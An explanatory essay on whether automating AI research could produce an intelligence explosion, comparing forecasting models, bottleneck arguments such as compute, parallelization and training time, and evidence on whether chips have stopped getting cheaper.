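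In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speedup would take 20 percent longer than the previous one. But the model's settings are very uncertain, and the doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within a year and a 43 percent chance that it follows within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to making hardware.

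An earlier model by the same group, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast coding automation three to five years sooner. The group found that this model had left out diminishing returns. In it, a single doubling of research speed by AI made software improve at twice the old rate forever, which amounts to setting β to zero. Correcting this and lowering the estimated help from early AI systems accounted for about two of the five years in their main comparison. A change of a few years is large for this kind of forecast, and this one came largely from revising the equations rather than from news about AI.

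The replacement is fragile too. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one setting alone, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR therefore built a version with 8 parameters instead of 33. With S for the level of software, its main equation is

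dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human researchers, and C is compute. Humans do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating half the tasks doubles each human's effective labour, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labour and compute contribute. The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve and never quite reaches 100 percent.

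Kwa assumed that between 25 and 50 percent of AI research and development was automated in January 2026 and that software was improving fivefold a year. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times the research output.

| Model | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AGI | 2040 with the original settings; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
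| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Full automation of coding | Lifland: late 2030, adjusted to mid-2032; Kokotajlo: 2029, adjusted to 2030 |
| Kwa's model (February 2026) | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |

Kwa's result depends much more on compute, so the similar dates don't show agreement on the feedback loop. Kwa's ranges put α at about 0.2. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation multiplies effective labour by 50, but this raises research output only about 2.2-fold (50 to the power 0.2). Most of the increase in research output comes from compute, C, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If the number of chips stopped growing and AI did all the research, α would take the place of λ. Since β is between 0.3 and 1 in this model, r would nearly always be below 1, and progress would fade.

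Kwa's model is therefore weak evidence for or against a software intelligence explosion. It leaves out research taste, and Kwa does not offer it as a forecast of what happens after full automation. It suggests that AI could automate nearly all AI research by the early 2030s without a runaway feedback loop. Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Nobody can check the model against the past, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

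### The slower loop through hardware

AI can also help improve the chips it runs on. Chan and colleagues mention AlphaChip as an early example. This Google DeepMind system arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip, and Google has used it for several generations of its Tensor Processing Units. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from the same company, proposed a simpler arithmetic circuit for a later generation and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about one percent. Gains of this size are useful to Google but far too small to drive a feedback loop.

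Better software can run on existing chips the same day, while a better chip design helps only after the new chips are made and installed. The slowest feedback loop is chip production, in which AI and robots would build the factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will automate this loop last.

The slower loops may be stronger, though. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that each loop alone would accelerate progress at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. They are most confident about production because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, so any improvement in the robots would push r above 1. These are rough judgments in a research note, and they ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

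Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can accelerate it together. Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, so that 1 percent more research effort in both fields improves software by about 0.8 percent and chips by about 0.5 percent. The number of automated researchers depends on software and chips multiplied together, so it grows by about 1.3 percent. This is more than the initial 1 percent, so growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration is that the r values add up to more than 1.

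Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to the whole economy. Advances in one research field raise productivity in others, and the extra economic output pays for more research and more chips. Their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that growth would become explosive if AI did 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years.

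The 13 percent is so low because, in the model, a growing supply of AI work can make up for a fixed supply of human work without limit. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks and the AI workforce grows a thousandfold, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, with no increase in human work. That is implausible where the human tasks are indispensable, just as a factory with a fixed number of wheels can't build more cars by adding engines.

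Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They also note that output might take many decades to reach infinity close to the threshold. The 13 percent figure is therefore better read as evidence that the loops reinforce each other than as a level at which to expect an explosion.

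### How steep the acceleration can get

With r = 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 19.4 months. The equation therefore predicts infinitely good software less than two months after the pace reaches ten times its starting value. Nobody expects this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that part of the problem is the assumption that researchers benefit from every improvement the instant they make it.

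In practice, automated researchers have to test each improvement and often train a new model. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even a minute, then only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the software can't become infinitely good by any date. For that to happen, generation times would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly.

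In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI doing the work behind Moore's law, with each doubling of chip speed also doubling the speed of the AI. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so all the doublings together take no more than four years. But if the doublings took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

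A minimum generation time prevents infinite growth but has a smaller effect on the early acceleration. In the r = 1.5 example, if the automated researchers switch to the improved software only once a month, the same equation gives about 21 months for the ten doublings instead of 17.5. If they switch every three months, which is about how long a large training run can take today, the doublings take about 25 months. They would take 40 months with no acceleration, so delays of this length preserve most of the speedup.

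Ord thinks an explosion would probably pass through several phases. Progress would start as exponential at a human pace, accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, and then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time stopped falling. It would finally level off because of limits in the hardware, the training data or the kind of algorithm in use. Software could level off far below the theoretical limits of intelligence.

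It would be hard to tell from early data how far an explosion will go. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third never reaches infinity if the pattern continues, even though it looks like a runaway process. An r above 1 over some range is evidence of more acceleration to come, but r can change later. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

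The choice of measure can also mislead. The AI Futures Model lets the time horizon reach infinity, on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI does the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability. It might still learn slowly or lack originality, and a later system could be far better.

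In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself will probably not set off an intelligence explosion. But a large speedup doesn't require one. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as humans and the pace then stayed there, AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human research.

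## The view that bottlenecks will absorb most of the speedup

For research to go ten times faster, everything it depends on has to keep up with the larger research staff. Several economists and forecasters expect that it won't. They accept that companies may soon run huge numbers of automated researchers, but think these would often be waiting for chips, people, each other's results or a factory to open.

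Two well-known sceptics are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they argue that an intelligence explosion is implausible, but they still expect the economy to double every year or two eventually. They doubt that AI software can advance rapidly while chips, data and the rest of the economy stay roughly as they are.

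### Scarce compute

AI companies are short of computing power for experiments rather than short of researchers, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* It cites a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that the project would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute".

Automated researchers would make the shortage worse, because they run on chips too. Inference Magazine guesses, very roughly, that companies use 60 percent of their compute to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. If automated researchers take their chips from the share for experiments, one whose ideas are only as good as the human staff's is not worth running. But a company could instead use chips that now serve customers, which is the assumption behind the estimate of 20 million automated researchers.

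That estimate may also be too high. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as the work gets more complicated. Computers are billions of times faster at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in early 2025 AI agents were less than 10 times faster at the online research they could do.

To work out how much scarce compute would slow research, economists use a formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

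Y = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, human and automated. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters compared with labour. The exponent ρ describes how easily one can replace the other and determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution after its assumption that σ stays the same however much of each input a company uses.

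When ρ is below 0, extra labour runs into a ceiling. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. A negative power of a huge number is almost zero, so the term with L disappears and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, the formula gives these speedups on an unchanged stock of chips:

| ρ | σ | 10× the labour | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
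| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | No ceiling |

Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a post in which Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. That argument also requires research to get harder, so that the pace of progress drops once extra labour can no longer raise it. By itself, the formula only limits the pace to less than six times today's, and a company that stayed close to that limit would pass a tenfold improvement fairly quickly.

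Estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100. The weight a gets less attention but matters about as much. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 400 if a is 0.3 and only 6 if a is 0.7. The Gemini researcher guessed that ten times the compute would yield five times the pace, which implies that a is about 0.75 and the ceiling about 4. That offhand guess is a poor basis for a forecast, but the usual ceiling of 32 is not much better founded, because it comes from setting a to 0.5 for convenience.

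Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers. Forethought expects ρ to be closer to 0 than in manufacturing because researchers can redesign their experiments to use less compute.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One explanation is that better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which turn out to save compute. If so, models that attribute software progress to labour alone overstate the case for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that accounting for compute cuts the returns to research effort about threefold,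 to below 1.

Erdil adds that many important software advances only help at large scale. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore have fewer such advances left to find than its past record suggests.

The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the number of chips doubles it. Erdil can therefore doubt a software intelligence explosion and still find a broader economic one plausible, because AI that has automated much of the economy can supply more chips and data as well as more research labour. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, AI software progress will be ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He says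 his arguments against this are not very strong.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go to work that AI can't speed up and that can't overlap with the rest. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can't be sped up more than tenfold.

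Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole and gets a maximum speedup of 1/(1−f), where f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate. He counts peer review among the bottlenecks and admits that the calculation is simplistic.

Sceptics expect the remaining share to be large. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks depend on acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of a long project, rather than on reasoning. Erdil therefore expects AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

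This argument has since weakened. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success.

The limit of ten also holds only while the remaining share of tasks stays at 10 percent. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks, the limit rises to 20, and if only 1 percent remains, it rises to 100. So if the remaining share halves every six months, the limit doubles over the same period, and research can keep accelerating even though some tasks are always left for people. Davidson and colleagues found the same for economic growth.

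People can also move to whatever work is left. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research capacity that a company can have with unlimited AI labour:

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily more of one research task can make up for less of another. This σ is different from the one for labour and compute. At σ = 0, the lowest possible value, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If 90 percent of them are automated, the humans can all work on the remaining 10 percent, so the company has the research capacity of ten times its human staff. At σ = 0.5, it has the capacity of a hundred times its staff. With 99 percent automated, the multiples are 100 at σ = 0 and 10,000 at σ = 0.5.

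These higher limits apply only if more people can speed up the remaining tasks. Ten people can't finish a ten-day clinical observation in a day. For work like that, the limit is still 1/(1−f), no matter how many researchers AI has freed.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the growth economist Benjamin Jones models a field's speedup as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The 100-day project shows why the share is so important. If AI does 90 percent of the work, raising its speed on that work from 10x to 100x increases the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2. If AI then does 99 percent of the work at 100x, the overall speedup rises to 50. A forecaster who considers only how fast AI does the tasks it has already mastered can therefore miss most of the speedup or predict one that doesn't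 happen.

### Research that can't be divided

Even if AI does all the research and the company has plenty of chips, progress could be slower than the usual models predict, because more researchers help only if there is separate useful work for them to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, summarises his paper on this problem, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

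Trammell starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a company that doubles its research staff may not double its useful discoveries, because finding the same algorithm twice is worth no more than finding it once.

The standard research equation allows for some duplication by setting λ below 1, but it still implies that a company could reach any pace with enough researchers. Trammell considers this implausible. A robot factory won't double its productivity within ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

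He therefore assumes that research also needs what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, limits the useful research effort. In the notation of the research equation, this replaces R with the smaller of R and P, where P is the number of researchers that a company can usefully employ at once:

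growth rate of A ∝ min(R, P)^λ · A^(−β)

The outcome after full automation then depends on how fast P grows. If it grows at least as fast as the number of automated researchers, nothing changes. If it grows more slowly but still outpaces the rising difficulty of research, Trammell finds that an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

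The earlier example with r = 1.5 and λ = 1 starts with a doubling time of four months and takes 17.5 months for ten doublings. Suppose P is the limit from the start. If P doubles each time the software doubles, ten doublings still take 17.5 months. If P grows by 74 percent each time, they take about 27 months. If it grows by 59 percent, they take 40 months and progress doesn't accelerate. If it grows any more slowly, progress slows down.

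Trammell gives two reasons why P might not keep up. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner.

The other is coordination. Brooks's law holds that the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this to teams of people and AI systems. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand form nearly half a million. Copies of one AI model also tend to share the same biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

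Even so, he thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. New copies of a model can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment records. This could raise P enormously when AI takes over from people. Each automated researcher can also become more intelligent, which helps even if adding more researchers no longer does. Developers may eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams. AI models also presumably won't leave to found competitors, as star researchers do.

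The paper therefore weakens the evidence for an explosion more than the prediction itself. If software has historically improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model also rules out an explosion from software alone. But faster improvement is no longer enough to predict one, because the outcome also depends on P, and hardly anyone has studied how fast P grows.

### Work that takes calendar time

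Some steps take a certain amount of time no matter how many researchers or chips are available. According to Ord, the time for one cycle of improvement varies widely. Rewriting an AI agent's scaffold, the program that organises its work, can take seconds. Improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. The fastest cycles don't help much by themselves, because an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of improvements.

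For AI software, Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most important delay. A company that needs a new three-month run for each improvement can complete four cycles a year. To progress ten times as fast as before, it would have to achieve in each cycle what used to take two and a half years. That would be hard but not impossible, so a minimum training time does not limit the pace as strictly as a fixed stock of chips might. Companies can also make quicker improvements to a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these delays would slow progress or how much the workarounds could help.

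Better chips take longer to help, because they require years of manufacturing and construction. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), includes adjustment costs for compute and other capital to reflect the difficulty of expanding production quickly, whereas forecasters often assume that more investment immediately buys proportionally more compute. The ceiling on software progress rises in proportion to the number of chips, so if AI companies reach it, further acceleration depends partly on how fast chipmakers can build factories.

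A shortage of data can cause similar delays. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for the shortage by learning from their own attempts, since a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. AI research shares some of this advantage. In biology, progress might depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, less reliable and more expensive.

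The case for bottlenecks is stronger in most laboratory sciences than in AI software. Inference Magazine considers the number of experiments researchers can run the most likely limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine. Even after the research is done, the result may take a long time to help anyone. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to patients one by one.

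### What would count against this view

Two researchers wrote METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), working with seven other economists on models of AI accelerating its own development. They considered whether this acceleration could be limited by shortages of data, experiments or compute, or by AI's research skills being too narrow to help with much else. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

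For now, evidence that a company had doubled its pace of research would fit the sceptics' view about as well as their opponents'. With ten times the research labour, the formula gives speedups between 1.8 and 3.2 for every value of ρ in the table. These speedups differ much more when labour has grown a thousandfold, which no company has yet achieved.

The event Erdil gives a 10 percent chance would be much stronger evidence against this view. With an unchanged stock of chips, a tenfold pace would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 and a = 0.5. Doubling the chips would raise that ceiling to about 11, but a tenfold pace would still require roughly 3,500 times the labour. Ho and Whitfill suggest a way to test for the bottleneck without waiting for an explosion, by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with many automated researchers and little compute progressed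 almost as fast as teams with a lot of compute, the compute bottleneck would be weak.

To test how well research can be parallelized, Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. If a thousand agents got ten times as much done as a hundred, and better coordination tools kept raising the number that could work together, his limit on parallelization would be far away. He also suggests studying whether past improvements to NanoGPT training work independently of each other. If most do, researchers could have found them all at once, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them one after another.

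The view would also be weaker if the share of research that only people can do kept shrinking at a steady rate without leveling off, or if training runs got much shorter while each new model improved as much as before. Outsiders can see little of this today. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves, and how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers.

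## Has computing stopped getting cheaper?

If research has to wait for compute, its pace depends partly on what compute costs. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, even though many chip analysts say that transistors stopped getting cheaper more than a decade ago, with the manufacturing generation called 28 nanometres. Both can be roughly right, because designers now get far more work out of each transistor, and only about three cents of each dollar that an AI company pays Nvidia for a chip go to making the transistors that do the calculating.

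### Cost per transistor since 28 nanometres

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, which once described part of the transistor but is now little more than a label. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, pointed out in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that from 28 nm to 4 nm the label shrank sevenfold, while the spacing of a chip's metal wires shrank a little less than threefold.

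In the industry's first decades, the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Zvi Or-Bach was among the first to argue that this decline had ended. He had a commercial interest in the claim, because he runs MonolithIC 3D, a chip company that develops ways of stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, 2012) relied on a chart from the consultancy IBS, and by 2014 Or-Bach had named 28 nm as the turning point. The consulting firm McKinsey gave a similar warning at around the same time.

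Better support came in 2023, when Milind Shah of Google spoke at an industry conference. According to Or-Bach, Shah said that the usual reduction in cost, to 0.7 times that of the previous generation, had "stalled at 28 nm". Shah's chart shows the cost of 100 million gates, the small circuits that carry out logical operations. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes this cost as flat or even rising since 28 nm.

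Intel disagreed. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), who then ran the company's manufacturing, calculated cost per transistor by multiplying the cost per square millimetre by the area of a transistor. The cost per square millimetre had been rising faster than before, but three-dimensional transistors and finer patterning had also made the area shrink faster than before. Intel's cost per transistor therefore stayed on its old downward trend as far as 14 nm. Holt was no more neutral than Or-Bach, because Intel was selling the benefits of shrinking transistors.

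A 2020 estimate by CSET, a policy research centre, also contradicts a stall at 28 nm:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price of a chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer (first row divided by second) | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

The number of chips per wafer rises because CSET priced the same circuitry each time. Transistors therefore got about 30 percent cheaper between 16 nm and 7 nm, then stopped getting cheaper. Jones, who sells cost models to the chip industry, objected in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET had used the same ratio of capital costs to other costs and profit for every generation. He found its wafer prices too low for the oldest processes and too high for 5 nm. Correcting both errors would make the decline steeper.

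Apple's phone chips offer another check. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer, increased over 3X* gives figures from the analyst Ben Bajarin for chips made by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest contract chipmaker. Between the 28 nm chip of 2013 and the 3 nm chip of 2024:

- The number of transistors rose from 1 billion to 20 billion.
- The price of silicon rose from 7 to 25 cents per square millimetre, or about 3.6-fold.
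- The chips stayed about the same size, so the price per transistor fell by about 80 percent.

Apple's chips ranged from 80 to 125 square millimetres. Even if the first chip was the smallest and the last was the largest, the price per transistor fell by about 70 percent. Most of the gains in density came early, and the largest were at the 10 nm and 7 nm nodes.

The evidence fits a decline in transistor costs that slowed and ended around 7 nm better than a complete stop at 28 nm. Shah's chart may differ because of the age of the factories. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, after which, Jones finds, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half and customers get part of the saving. Comparing prices in a single year therefore makes the older transistors look cheaper relative to new ones than they would if the factories were the same age.

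### Why shrinking no longer saves money

Processors keep the data they need most often in on-chip memory called SRAM. According to Or-Bach, SRAM cells stopped shrinking at the 5 nm process node. The cells depend on a close match between very small transistors, and random differences matter more as transistors shrink. Tom's Hardware gives slow SRAM scaling as the main reason for the weak density gains in Apple's recent chips.

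Suppose memory takes up 30 percent of a chip's area and logic the other 70. A new process that halves the area of the logic but not the memory shrinks the chip from 100 units to 65, so density rises 1.54-fold instead of doubling. A second process that does the same shrinks the chip from 65 units to 47.5, and density rises only 1.37-fold. If wafers get 50 percent more expensive each time, the first step leaves the cost per transistor roughly unchanged and the second raises it by about 10 percent.

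Designers can avoid some of this by making the memory separately on an older, cheaper process and joining the pieces in one package. The chip designer AMD does this in some of its processors. But joining the pieces adds its own cost and tends to increase power use.

The equipment has also become very expensive. Printing the finest patterns takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines reportedly cost $120 million each in 2020, and a newer model costs about $200 million. A 5 nm wafer can go through up to 14 rounds of this printing. A leading-edge factory now costs $20–30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

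Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at 2 nm and 1.6 nm. At full output, that capacity produces 3 million wafers in five years. Writing off the investment over that time adds about $5,300 to the cost of a 5 nm wafer and nearly $10,000 to the cost of one at the newer processes. One reason for the increase is that factories can reuse less of their old equipment, because the newest processes change the shape of the transistor and move the power lines to the back of the wafer. At the last major transition, factories reused 60 to 70 percent of their equipment.

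Few companies can afford this. In the early 2000s, more than 20 could make the most advanced chips, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still try. TSMC had 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung, in second place, had 7 percent, according to PhoneArena. Such a dominant supplier can charge well above its costs, so wafer prices are a poor guide to manufacturing costs.

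### Wafer prices at 3, 2 and 1.6 nanometres

TSMC does not publish its prices, and press reports about them conflict. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts a 3 nm wafer at $18,000–20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. PhoneArena cites a Taiwanese report that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000–27,000, which would make the increase from 3 nm to 2 nm much smaller.

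To get the change in cost per transistor, divide the ratio of the wafer prices by the gain in density. TSMC advertises a density gain of at least 15 percent from 3 nm to 2 nm for a chip with a typical mix of circuits. With exactly 15 percent:

| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Change in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $30,000 | +67% | +45% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% | +30% |
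| $25,000 | $30,000 | +20% | +4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | +11% | −3% |

So at the same wafer price of $30,000, the cost of transistors either rises sharply or barely changes. A chip that is mostly logic would do somewhat better than the table shows, because logic still shrinks more than memory.

The case for a rise in cost per transistor is stronger at 1.6 nm, a process TSMC calls A16. HWCooling reports that wafers could cost up to $45,000, 50 percent more than at 2 nm, while TSMC promises only 7 to 10 percent higher transistor density. At that price, the cost per transistor would rise another 36 to 40 percent.

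Bajarin's own model covers large AI chips and accounts for the many that are defective. It estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, with a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost rises than he is in the specific figures. The model still relies on estimated wafer prices, so it is not independent evidence against a smaller increase.

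### What a dollar of AI chips buys

For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI added up the performance of all AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance means the peak operations per second on the specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The data cover 24 kinds of chip.

Under this weighting, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score as before. An AI company that can switch to shorter numbers without losing accuracy therefore gains more than the index shows.

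The index rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A trend fitted through the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year.

Growth was uneven, so neither rate describes any single year well. The index grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relatives. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Buyers gained much more from the new generation than from falling prices of existing chips. On a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the H100 scored 0.80 in early 2023, and the best-selling Blackwell chip, the GB300, scores 2.33.

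Performance per dollar has also grown by about 49 percent a year over a longer period. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did nine years earlier, in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower rate for the industry as a whole, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32 percent a year.

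More transistors explain only part of the 200-fold gain. The GB300 has about 208 billion transistors, 14 times as many as the P100's roughly 15 billion, so each transistor must do about 14 times as much of this work per second. Performance per dollar could therefore have risen even if the cost per transistor had not changed.

### Where the performance came from

Dally has twice broken down the improvement in Nvidia's chips since 2012 into separate factors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he explained a thousandfold gain up to the H100, and in a 2026 lecture he explained a 5,000-fold gain up to Blackwell. He did not give a number for complex instructions in the lecture, but dividing the total gain by the other factors leaves a factor of about 13.

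| Source of the gain | Up to the H100 | Up to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Better transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Shorter numbers save so much energy because a chip multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. Two 32-bit numbers need about 1,000 such steps, while two 16-bit numbers need about 250, so halving the length cuts the energy by a factor of four. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Dally described the last step as worth almost another factor of four, but his total of 32 implies only a factor of two.

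Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. Fetching and decoding one instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the instruction is to multiply two numbers and add a third, the arithmetic takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 percent of the energy is overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that multiply two small grids of numbers with a single instruction. That instruction performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. The energy per operation falls about 14-fold, from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, which is close to Dally's factor.

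The smaller factors are less reliable. Skipping zeros works only if developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) to zero and then retrain the network. Using two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip doubles its performance but also doubles the silicon it needs, so performance per dollar improves little. Dally admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by counting the two pieces as one chip.

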